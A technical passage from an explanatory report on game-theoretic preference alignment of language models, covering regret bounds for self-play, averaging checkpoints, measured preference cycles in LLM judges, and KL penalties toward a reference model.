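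For ordinary training with finite steps, the argument uses regret, which measures how much better a player would have done by sticking to the best single response throughout. In self-play, the policy's payoff against itself is zero in every round. The regret after T rounds is thus the total payoff that the best fixed response would have earned against π₁, …, π_T. Dividing by T gives its payoff against the average policy

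π̄ = (π₁ + π₂ + … + π_T) / T,

and the duality gap is twice the best opponent's payoff. So the duality gap of the average policy equals twice the regret per round. A run can go around in circles and still have low regret, because a response that beats the policies on one side of the circle loses to those on the other.

It remains to show that the regret is low, and the divergence formula from the start of the section does this too. The formula holds for any opponent ρ in place of π*:

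KL(ρ‖π_{t+1}) − KL(ρ‖π_t) = d_t − η · ρᵀMπ_t

Add this up over T rounds. The changes in divergence telescope, leaving only the starting and final values. The final divergence cannot be negative, so

η · (ρᵀMπ₁ + … + ρᵀMπ_T) ≤ K + (d₁ + … + d_T),

where K = KL(ρ‖π₁) is the opponent's divergence from the starting policy. Intuitively, an opponent that kept winning would pull the policy toward itself, and it has only K nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms) to use up.

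Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives d_t ≤ η²/8. Dividing by ηT, we get

ρᵀMπ̄ ≤ K/(ηT) + η/8.

The drift d appears in both proofs. It pushes the individual policies away from the equilibrium and limits how fast their average approaches it. In continuous time there is no drift, so only the K/(ηT) term remains, where ηT is the elapsed time.

The bound is smallest when η = √(8K/T). If ρ is the best opponent of the average policy, doubling the bound gives

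duality gap of π̄ ≤ 2√(K/2T).

Wu and colleagues' theorem for SPPO is of this type, and they base their proof on a 1999 result by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. The theoretical version of DNO also returns the uniform mixture of all its policies, as Tsai and colleagues note, while the practical version keeps a single checkpoint. More recently, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends SPPO to a preference model that changes during training, but its theorem still bounds the duality gap of the average policy. The bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, provided that the error from the changing preference model shrinks equally fast on average.

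Choosing the step size η requires knowing the length of the run in advance. If η stays fixed, the bound on the gap never falls below η/4, and Cheung notes that the classical analysis does not establish whether the average converges at all. Shrinking η over time solves the problem.

Even a fixed step size can give a useful guarantee. After 5,000 rounds of exact multiplicative weights on the three-response game, with η = 0.3 and the starting point Liu and colleagues used, the average policy is guaranteed to win at least 46% of the time against every opponent. By then, the final policy may put almost all its probability on a single response, and some opponent would beat such a policy at least 80% of the time.

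### How many rounds the guarantee needs

To bring the gap down to 0.1, so that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, the bound requires 2√(K/2T) ≤ 0.1. This means T ≥ 200K, with η = 0.2. The number of rounds depends on how far the strongest opponent is from the starting policy:

| Opponent | K in nats | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any single response in the three-response game, from a uniform start | 1.1 | 220 |
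| The best of 1,000 samples from the starting model | at most 5.9 | about 1,200 |
| A single response with a starting probability of e^−100 | 100 | 20,000 |

A value of 100 is not extreme for a language model, because any particular long answer is improbable, even an ordinary one. If the starting model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 61%, the whole answer has a probability of about e^−100.

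However, an opponent that always gives one exact answer may be too demanding a test. Many prompts have a large number of differently worded answers that are about equally good, and an opponent that spreads its probability over them has a much smaller K. The middle row is less demanding for that reason, but its guarantee after 1,200 rounds holds only for opponents within 5.9 nats of the starting model.

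Even the lower figure from the bound is far beyond current practice with large rounds. Liu and colleagues trained for 18 rounds, which took about 100 hours on eight GPUs, and note that such long runs are rare. At that speed, 20,000 rounds would take more than twelve years. With K = 100 and T = 18, the bound on the gap is 3.3, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

A method that draws fresh samples for every gradient update could make 20,000 updates in a normal training run. But each update is a noisy, partial version of the exact step the theorem assumes, so updates can't be counted one-for-one as rounds.

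The bound is also a worst case. It replaces every d_t with η²/8, which is 0.125 at η = 1, while the drift in the worked example was only 0.0046. Averages can therefore improve much faster than the table suggests. In an experiment with ten strategies per player, *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* found that regret grew roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, even though the individual strategies did not settle. But a developer doesn't know the strongest opponent, so they can't easily tell how much faster than the worst case a given run is converging.

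### What it would mean to deploy the average

The average policy is easy to sample from in principle. We can keep all T checkpoints and, for each prompt, draw one at random to generate the whole response. Each response then takes no more computation than usual, because only one model runs.

Using the average is difficult because all the models must stay available, since any of them might be needed for the next prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 20,000 checkpoints would fill 320 terabytes. Liu and colleagues knew of no one who had served a language model this way. Storing only a small set of changed weights for each checkpoint would save a lot of space, but the system would still have to switch between thousands of variants.

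Users might also notice the switch between checkpoints, since someone who asks similar questions twice could get answers from models at opposite ends of the cycle. The 50% guarantee applies to the random draw as a whole, but a single checkpoint may be easy to beat.

The draw has to happen once per response. Suppose one checkpoint always answers "yes, yes" and another always answers "no, no". Drawing one checkpoint per response always gives one of these two answers. Averaging their next-token probabilities at every position would produce "yes, no" a quarter of the time, an answer neither checkpoint gives.

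Averaging the checkpoints' weights gives a single model of the normal size, but this differs from averaging their policies. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and half the checkpoints give the better one a probability of 90% while the other half give it 0.1%. The average policy gives it 45%. If the network's only parameters were the scores of the two responses, averaging the weights would give it 8.7%, because a model's probabilities depend on the exponentials of its scores. In a deep network, the relationship between weights and probabilities is more complicated, and the regret argument provides no guarantee for the weight-averaged model.

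A developer could instead train one new model to imitate responses drawn from the whole collection. Johannes Heinrich and David Silver used this idea for poker in 2016 in neural fictitious self-play, which trains a separate network to copy the player's average past behavior. If the copy's distribution over responses differs from the true average by a total variation distance of δ (the largest difference in the probability of any set of responses), its win rate against any opponent is at most δ lower than the true average's. But for long responses, small errors at each token can add up to a large δ.

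### Training against a population

Other methods use the past policies during training. The oldest is fictitious play, in which each new policy is the best response to the average of all the earlier ones. It is the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size goes to infinity, because multiplicative weights exponentiates the step size times each response's total past payoff, and in the limit all the probability goes to the response with the highest total.

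Fictitious play on the three-response game shows that the average policy can be much harder to beat than the individual policies. The first policy always answers c. The best response is then a for two rounds, b for three and c for five. Each of these eleven policies always gives the same response and loses to some opponent at least 80% of the time. Their average is (2/11, 3/11, 6/11), which no opponent beats more than 54.5% of the time.

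Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges in every zero-sum game, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks like 1/√T. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves this rate for a family of games that extends weighted rock-paper-scissors to any number of strategies, no matter how the players break ties. For the same games, it also proves this rate for gradient descent with large constant steps from almost every starting point.

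Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, make better use of the population. PSRO estimates the win rate between each pair of policies collected so far, solves that small game exactly, trains a new policy against the resulting mixture, and adds it to the collection. In the three-response game, it would start with c, add a, and then b as the best response to a. The collection would then contain every response, so solving the small game would give the exact equilibrium with just three policies.

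With a language model, each addition to the population requires a separate training run, which is not guaranteed to find the best response. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the population. Twenty policies make 190 pairs, and detecting a difference of about three points takes about 900 comparisons per pair, or about 171,000 calls to the judge in total. The result is still a mixture of several models, although PSRO may need far fewer of them than uniform averaging.

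Nash-EMA, which Munos and colleagues present as a variation inspired by fictitious play, avoids storing a population of models. It keeps one extra set of weights, an exponential moving average of the current model's past weights, and trains the current model against the policy those weights define. Munos and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation to playing against a mixture of past policies. The approximation is good when the recent models are close together, because a network's output probabilities then change almost linearly with its weights. It is worst in a wide cycle, where the models are far apart. If the average covers a short period compared with one full cycle, the averaged model also follows the current one around the cycle, and training against it differs little from plain self-play.

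## How often are preferences cyclic enough to cause trouble?

Plain self-play settles down when one response beats all the others, even if those others form cycles, but it has trouble settling when no such response exists. In published measurements of language-model judges, the share of response triples that form cycles ranges from under 1% to nearly 25%, the rate coin flips would produce. There is much less evidence about people's preferences.

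### Self-play converges when there is a Condorcet winner

Suppose a response w beats every other response by a margin of at least m, so that P(w ≻ y) ≥ ½ + m. The equilibrium π* always answers w, and the divergence KL(π*‖π) is simply −log π(w). Let q = 1 − π(w) be the probability that the current policy gives to everything else. By the formula of the previous section, one multiplicative weights step changes the divergence by

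d − η(Mπ)(w).

Since w ties with itself and beats the rest by at least m, its payoff (Mπ)(w) is at least mq. The drift d also shrinks with q, because nearly all the policy's samples are w when q is small. For η up to 1, d is at most η²q/5. The change is therefore at most −ηq(m − η/5), which is negative whenever η is below 5m. With a margin of two percentage points, any step size below 0.1 moves the policy toward w in every round until it always answers w.

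Convergence can still be slow. Suppose w wins 60% of the time against everything else but starts with a probability of e^−100. With η = 0.25, each exact step raises log π(w) by at most 0.025, so convergence takes at least 4,000 rounds.

A game can have a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other, even when weaker responses form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give a game in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. They also prove that if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there is a cycle among the top responses. Every equilibrium then mixes at least three responses, and self-play circles among them.

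### Do cycles become inevitable as responses multiply?

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, k people each rank n responses, and the majority decides each pair. Each person picks a favorite, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the rest the same way, and so on. The weights all lie between two fixed positive bounds.

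For any fixed number of people k ≥ 3, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast in the number of responses n. The chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like n^(1 − k/⌈k/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors. For three people this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance. For a large panel, the rate is close to 1/n.

These cycles arise because the panel is small. In this model, a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ with probability λ_y/(λ_y + λ_y′), where λ_y is the weight of y. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ_y as the score, so the population has no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is its Condorcet winner. If 60% of the population prefers one response to another, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer the other response 35% of the time, but a majority of 301 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. A preference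 model trained on many annotators estimates the population's percentages, and for a fixed list of responses, these cycles disappear as the number of annotators grows.

The bounds on the weights matter too. If the largest weight is nine times the smallest, the worst response still beats the best one 10% of the time, whereas gibberish would win less often than that. The theorem is most relevant when a few people judge many good responses of similar quality.

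Real populations can also disagree in ways that no common set of weights describes. Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle would persist in a population with a million copies of each. Liu, Long and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produce a cycle. Every division counts as equally likely in that simulation, so the 6% is not an estimate for any actual population.

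### Measured cycles in judges

A judge that flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Rank?* that the largest possible share of cyclic triples also approaches 25% as the number of items grows. A rate of 5% is therefore a fifth of the rate for random judging.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) compared three models at a time on their responses to the same instructions. They showed the judge each pair of responses twice in each order and averaged the results. Gupta and Kumar (*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, 2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three verdicts per pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for long answers to questions.

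| Study | Judge | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

All these judges are well behind today's best models. It is unclear whether better judges cycle less. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to random, which suggests they do, but Gemini-2.5 cycled three times as often as GPT-4o despite being newer.

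Gupta and Kumar stress that preferences on individual documents can be cyclic even when the average rate is low. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. This is partly because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, any of which can be cyclic. If cycles occurred independently across triples at Llama's rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one, and the actual figure was 33%. Mistral's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. At its rate of 4.1%, independent cycles would appear in 90% of documents, but only half had one. On Mistral's worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum possible is 20.

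A document with a cycle may still have a Condorcet winner, so these percentages overstate how often self-play would fail on the same eight summaries. However, self-play compares samples from a single model, which tend to be close in quality, and Xu and colleagues found the most cycles among outputs of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was 4.0% when the three models differed clearly and 8.5% when they were similar.

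The strength of cycles matters as well as their frequency. If no response in a cycle beats another more than 52% of the time, even the worst choice wins at least 48% of the time against any of the others. Counts of cyclic triples don't measure strength, since a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% preference.

Averaging over prompts also hides cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they compared 20 models by their average win rates. That is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so for training, where a rival can exploit each prompt separately.

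### What is known about people

Many preference datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, so they cannot reveal a cycle, which takes three comparisons among the same three responses. The closest human evidence comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), which reanalyzes answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a runaway car should hit.

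A mixture of three orderings fits these answers. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The third, with the remaining 15%, follows neither pattern.

This is strong evidence of disagreement but not of cycles. If 59% of people shared one strict ranking, their favorite would beat every alternative at least 59% of the time, making it a Condorcet winner. So a divided population can still have a clear majority choice. The components are noisier than strict rankings, however, so this example doesn't rule out cycles.

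### Three causes of the same table

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two thirds of the time. A population with preferences like Ana, Bob and Carla's would produce these win rates.

So would a single person who cares about accuracy, brevity and tone, if the three criteria rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b and the person decides each comparison by whichever criterion comes to mind. (If the person instead chose the response that is better on most criteria, the cycle would be certain rather than two thirds.)

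The third possibility is a judge that has no preference between the responses but in two thirds of comparisons picks whichever is shown first. This judge produces the same table if the data always show a before b, b before c and c before a.

In all three cases the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. This makes sense for a divided population, because for any fixed answer there is an alternative that two thirds of people would prefer. It also makes sense for the person with three criteria, because for any fixed answer there is an alternative that is better on two of them. When the cause is position bias, the mixture reflects only the order of presentation. If c is factually wrong and the judge can't tell, the equilibrium still gives c a third of the probability, and fixing this requires a better judge.

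Even when people truly disagree, the equilibrium does not represent them in proportion to their numbers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses with almost equal support. The equilibrium always gives the slightly more popular one, and switches to the other if a few people change their minds. Liu, Long and colleagues' conclusion that the game preserves minority preferences therefore holds only when there is no Condorcet winner.

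Showing each pair in both orders exposes some of the position bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found that position affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with a random order, but some cycles remained even where position changed no verdict.

Results are similarly mixed in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which had Llama 4 compare violations of different moral principles. Of the four most severe groups of violations, two each had one cyclic triple that persisted when the order was changed, and the other two had none.

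Cycles that survive such checks can still be mistakes. Chawla and colleagues tested seven language models on 50 items in each of four tasks, varying the prompt wording, order and labels. If a model's choices came from a single score for each item plus independent noise, then whenever A beat B and B beat C, A would beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. The models violated this condition more than such noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed, though a violation does not always create a cycle.

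Two of the tasks had factual answers, such as which of two US cities has more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B gave consistently confused answers about Denver, the 19th largest city by population. In the mixture of orderings that fits its answers, those with 41% of the weight rank Denver third, while the dominant ordering ranks it 41st. A mixture of orderings can therefore describe conflicting errors as well as conflicting values.

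### Separating scores from cycles

Any payoff matrix splits into a part that scores can explain and a part that they cannot:

M(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′) + C(y, y′)

Here f(y) is the average payoff of y against all the responses, and C is the cyclic remainder. In the report's three-response game, f is −0.033 for a, 0 for b and 0.033 for c. The remainder is much larger, at 0.367 for each win around the cycle, so the game is almost pure rock-paper-scissors. With three responses, the remainder is always one third of the sum of the payoffs around the cycle. If each person in a population ranks the responses consistently, the remainder cannot exceed 1/6, which is its value for Ana, Bob and Carla.

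*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds this split into a trained preference model. The log-odds that y beats y′ are

r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀWv(y′),

where r is an ordinary score, v is a vector of fixed length, and W is the negative of its own transpose. An earlier design, the general preference model, uses only the vector term. It can represent cycles, but for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles for which it cannot also represent a response that beats every member. Such a model could hide a real Condorcet winner and turn a game that converges into one that cycles. In the combined model, a high enough score always overrides the vector term.

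The combined model's measured gains are small. On RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, it scores 70.95% when built on Llama-3.1-8B, against 70.10% for plain Bradley-Terry and 70.08% for the better of two general preference models. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the scores are 57.63%, 55.93% and 56.40%. Most of the test asks for the correct answer among four, so it has a clear winner by design and provides little evidence about cycles. The experiment that tests cycles directly uses artificial ones, built from ratings on several criteria. The model also separates ranking from cycles imperfectly in practice, because the trained vectors do not average to zero as the theory requires, and the "cyclic" term can absorb part of the ranking.

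### Faster convergence near a score-based model

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that the size of the cyclic part controls how fast training can converge in the game with a KL penalty. Let D be the largest error left by the best fit of scores to the payoffs, and let β be the weight of the penalty. If D/β is below 1, repeatedly replacing the policy with the best response to it, counting the penalty, converges to the regularized equilibrium. Each replacement multiplies the total variation distance from that equilibrium by at most D/β.

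For three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, the largest payoff is 0.381, but D is only 0.027. D is above zero because win rates, unlike log-odds, are not exact differences of scores. With β = 0.1, each replacement reduces the distance to at most 27% of its previous value.

In the cyclic three-response game, D is 0.367, so D/β is 3.67 and this guarantee does not apply. A slower update, which also penalizes departure from the current policy, still converges. Its bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls by about 7% per round, so reducing the bound a hundredfold takes 64 rounds. Choosing the step size that gives this rate requires an estimate of D, and sampling from the updated policy is difficult for a language model.

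When D/β is small, the first replacement, starting from the reference policy, gives nearly the same policy as ordinary reward training with average payoffs as the reward. The second adds the main correction for cycles, and later ones change little. But D measures the worst case, so a single strongly cyclic triple can make it large even if all the others are consistent. This theorem therefore guarantees fast convergence only when all cycles are weak, even if they are rare.

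### Is an ordinary reward model enough?

A sceptic can argue that cycles are too rare to justify more complex methods. Good judges produce few of them, position bias explains some, and plain Bradley-Terry does about as well as a general preference model on Llama-3.1-8B. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) goes further and treats cycles as a sign of unreliable verdicts that should be filtered out. It states that its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mainly from random error.

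Gupta and Kumar provide some support for this view. They reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, and the resulting rankings agreed with human ones no better overall than simple win rates did. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise. However, the repair changed too little to be a strong test. For two of the four judges, the change in agreement was equivalent to swapping one pair among eight systems.

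The best argument for the preference game holds even if cycles are rare. As the earlier example of red and blue showed, a Bradley-Terry reward can miss a Condorcet winner that plain self-play with small steps can find. Cycles strengthen the case for the game only if they reflect real disagreement or competing criteria, and they also make its equilibrium hard to reach.

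## What does a penalty toward the reference model gain, and what does it cost?

A penalty for moving away from the reference model gives the preference game exactly one equilibrium, and self-play with small enough steps converges to it without averaging. But this is an equilibrium of the penalized game, so in the original game its policy can lose more than half the time, and its guarantee is weakest against opponents far from the reference. The weaker guarantee may be acceptable if the judge is unreliable on those opponents' responses.

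### The penalized game

Nash-MD, online IPO and several later methods use the payoff

J_β(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − ½ − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref)

Each player's payoff is reduced by β times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference π_ref, and the other player's payoff is increased by the same amount. The game therefore stays symmetric and zero-sum. Its equilibrium π_β guarantees a payoff of at least zero against every opponent, but only when the payoff includes both players' penalties.

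Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium π_β is unique. The penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in a player's own policy, so there is exactly one best response to each opponent π′, proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/β). Suppose π₁ and π₂ were both equilibria. Neither can have a positive payoff against the other, so both payoffs are zero. Zero is also the highest payoff any policy can get against π₂, so π₁ and π₂ are both best responses to π₂ and must be the same policy.

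Since π_β is its own best response, it satisfies the condition given earlier for online IPO, which in logarithms is

log π_β(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y ≻ π_β)/β − log Z,

where Z is again the normalizing constant. Economists call such a policy a quantal response equilibrium, as Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) note in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that Nash-MD and its successors all aim at this same fixed point.

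The equation also limits how much training can raise a response's probability. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Why the policy now spirals inward

The multiplicative weights step for the penalized game is

log π_new(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η · P(y ≻ π) − constant

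Each round moves the log-probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way back to the reference and then adds the usual reward for winning. Repeating the earlier calculation, with π_β as the target, gives

KL(π_β‖π_new) − KL(π_β‖π) = d′ − ηβ · [KL(π_β‖π) + KL(π‖π_β)]

The outward drift d′ is still never negative, and for small η it is about η²/2 times the variance of the responses' win rates after subtracting β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each. The new second term pulls the policy inward. Close to π_β, both terms shrink with the square of the distance, but the drift is proportional to η² and the pull only to η, so a small enough fixed step keeps the policy moving toward π_β all the way.

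Liu and colleagues give a sufficient condition. If training starts at the reference and 0 < η ≤ β/(β² + ½), then after k rounds

KL(π_β‖π) ≤ (1 − ηβ/2)^k · KL(π_β‖π_ref)

This is linear convergence, meaning the bound falls by a constant factor every round. The bound applies to the final policy, so there is no need to store old checkpoints.

The step size has to suit the penalty. In the three-response game with β = 0.01, a step size of η = 1 is too large, so a policy near π_β still spirals away from it.

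### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Nash-MD changes the opponent as well as the starting point of the step. Each round has three parts:

1. Form the geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with probabilities proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Measure each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Take a multiplicative weights step from the mixture, using those win rates.

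The update in the previous subsection also starts from the mixture, but it uses win rates against π_t. Munos and colleagues prove that after one round of Nash-MD, KL(π_β‖π_t) is at most (1 − ηβ) times its previous value, plus 2η². With a fixed step size η, this bound approaches 2η/β as the rounds continue. If η shrinks as 2/(β(t + 2)), the bound after T rounds is 8/(β²(T + 1)), however small the reference model's probabilities are.

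The practical version approximates the mixture and lets the reference's weight in it vary from 0 (plain self-play) to 1 (always playing against the reference). Munos and colleagues tried eight weights on a summarization task, with a large language model as the evaluator. The model trained with weight 0.125 beat every other model in the comparison, including the self-play model (59% of the time) and the one trained only against the reference (84%). But the win rate against self-play did not change smoothly with the weight. It fell to 50.4% at 0.25 and rose to 54.5% at 0.375, so the best weight is uncertain.

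### INPO: building the penalty into a pairwise loss

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoids the mixture by sampling only from the current model. Each round draws pairs of responses from π_t, asks the judge for one verdict per pair, and minimizes

L(π) = E[ ( log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − ηβ · log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)) − (1 − ηβ) · log(π_t(y⁺)/π_t(y⁻)) − η/2 )² ]

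When β = 0, this loss is the earlier IPO loss, and it works for the same reasons. Its exact minimizer is the penalized multiplicative weights step. The next round starts from the new policy, and the algorithm outputs the last policy.

Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) stays between −B and B for every response in every round. Their bound on the final divergence is 32 · max(Bβ, 1)² / (β²(T + 1)). Zhou and colleagues object that this assumption is unverified and not straightforward to verify.

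For exact updates that start at the reference, the assumption follows from the update rule if ηβ is at most 1. Apart from normalization, each round multiplies a response's log-ratio to the reference by 1 − ηβ and adds η times a win rate. The unnormalized log-ratio starts at zero and therefore stays between 0 and 1/β, so B = 1/β is large enough. This bound isn't guaranteed for a trained network, because its fitting errors can accumulate, especially on responses it never samples.

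At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 320,000 rounds under Zhang and colleagues' bound, 80,000 under the bound for Nash-MD, and only 630 under Liu and colleagues' theorem. That theorem also covers the exact INPO update.

Actual runs are far outside the theorem's conditions. For their INPO baselines, Liu and colleagues used η = 100 or 500 with ηβ fixed at 1/3. At η = 500, β is about 0.0007, and the theorem would allow a step size of only 0.0013. As with SPPO, the nominal η is a poor guide to how far the network moves. The equilibrium for such a small β could be hundreds of nats from the reference, so over a few rounds the penalty matters mainly because it moves each round's target a third of the way back to the reference.

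Zhang and colleagues also ran INPO without the penalty. Over three rounds with a preference model as judge, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 36.5% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a GPT-4 model to compare the answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The gains are small, and each training pair consisted of the best and worst of eight samples rather than being drawn at random, as the derivation requires.

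### What remains of the 50% guarantee

At the equilibrium π_β, the penalized payoff is at least zero against every opponent π. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π_β ≻ π) ≥ ½ + β·KL(π_β‖π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

If the opponent is the reference, the last term is zero, and π_β's win rate is at least one half plus an amount proportional to its KL divergence from the reference. This guarantee weakens as the opponent moves away from the reference, so Zhang and colleagues claim a win rate of at least one half only if the KL terms are negligible.

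When β = 0.1 and π_β is close enough to the reference that the bonus is negligible, the guarantee depends on how far the opponent is from the reference. An opponent that picks the best of eight samples from the reference is at most 1.2 nats away, and π_β is guaranteed to win at least 38% of the time against it. Against an opponent 5 nats away, the guaranteed win rate is zero, whereas at β = 0.01 it would be 45%.

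The inequality can be loose, and the equation for π_β gives the exact figure. Averaging it over π_β's own responses, whose win rates average ½, and subtracting the result gives

P(y ≻ π_β) − ½ = β · [ log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_β‖π_ref) ]

The response that does best against π_β is the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the reference model. The penalty keeps that probability from growing further, even though the response still wins against π_β more often than it loses.

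In the three-response game with reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the equilibrium moves from near the reference to near (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) as β falls:

| β | Equilibrium (a, b, c) | Worst opponent | Win rate against it | Rounds that guarantee a hundredfold smaller divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | always c | 36.0% | – |
| 1 | (0.185, 0.471, 0.344) | always c | 36.7% | 12 |
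| 0.1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | always c | 47.1% | about 470 |
| 0.01 | (0.356, 0.269, 0.375) | always a | 49.5% | about 46,000 |
| 0 | (0.364, 0.273, 0.364) | all tie | 50% | no convergence |

At β = 1, training converges in a few rounds but hardly improves on the reference. The duality gap is zero in the penalized game but still 0.27 in the original game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) calls this bias unavoidable for methods that keep the penalty.

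The row for β = 0.1 shows how the exact formula works. The probability of response c rises from 30% under the reference to 44.5% under π_β, a log-ratio of 0.395, and π_β is 0.101 nats from the reference. Subtracting 0.101 from 0.395 and multiplying by β gives 0.029, so c beats π_β 52.9% of the time and π_β wins the other 47.1%. The inequality alone would have guaranteed π_β only 39% against c.

Reducing β tenfold makes the guaranteed number of rounds grow about a hundredfold once β is small, because both the allowed step and the pull per unit of step shrink. These round counts are worst cases. With β = 0.1 and the largest step the theorem allows, a policy already near the equilibrium of this game needs only about 120 rounds, not 470. (Moving the reference during training can remove the bias without a tiny β, and when the original game has several equilibria, a vanishing β also affects which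 one training finds.)

### When the bias is the purpose

So far we have measured the penalty's downside by the judge's own verdicts. Munos and colleagues give two reasons to want the penalty anyway. The judge may be more accurate on responses like the reference model's, for instance because it was trained on such responses. The developer may also know that the reference model is safe and want to keep the new model close to it.

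Suppose all ordinary answers tie with one another, but the judge wrongly prefers one piece of gibberish to any of them 90% of the time. The reference produces the gibberish with probability e^−20, about two in a billion. The gibberish is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium of the original game always produces it. In the penalized game, its odds against the ordinary answers are its odds under the reference times e^(0.4/β). At β = 0.1 the model produces it about once in nine million answers, but the balance shifts around β = 0.02, and at β = 0.01 the model almost always produces it.

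The penalty would suppress a brilliant answer that deserved its 90% win rate just as strongly as it suppresses the gibberish, because the calculation is the same. Whether the penalized game is the better target therefore depends on whether rare responses with high win rates are more often judging mistakes or real improvements. With a small judge and a well-trained reference, mistakes seem more likely.

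In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) illustrate the case for the penalty with a toy game in which each player picks a number and the payoff used in training is slightly wrong. Training with a well-chosen penalty gets closer to the true equilibrium than training without one. But they placed the true equilibrium between the reference and the equilibrium of the wrong payoff, so a pull toward the reference was bound to help. If the reference had been on the other side of the wrong payoff's equilibrium, the same pull would have led away from the true equilibrium.

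### Does it have to be this KL penalty?

Tang and colleagues' method, regularized self-play policy optimization (RSPO), can add any penalty to the SPPO loss, which lets researchers compare several. The penalty used so far, KL(π‖π_ref), is called reverse KL. Forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π). The chi-squared penalty is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over responses y drawn from the reference model.

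The penalties differ most in how they treat large changes. The middle columns show the marginal penalty for giving a response more probability, relative to a response still at its reference probability. A negative value is a reward. The last column repeats the gibberish example.

| Penalty | Response 1,000 times likelier than under the reference | Response 1,000 times rarer | Probability of the gibberish at β = 0.1 |
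|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | −6.9 | 1 in 9 million |
| Forward KL | 1.0 | −999 | 75% |
| Chi-squared | 999 | −1.0 | 1 in 100 million |

Forward KL mainly prevents the model from dropping answers the reference model would give. Its penalty for promoting a new answer never exceeds β, which is too small here to outweigh the judge's mistake. Chi-squared penalizes promotion steeply but does little to stop the model from dropping answers.

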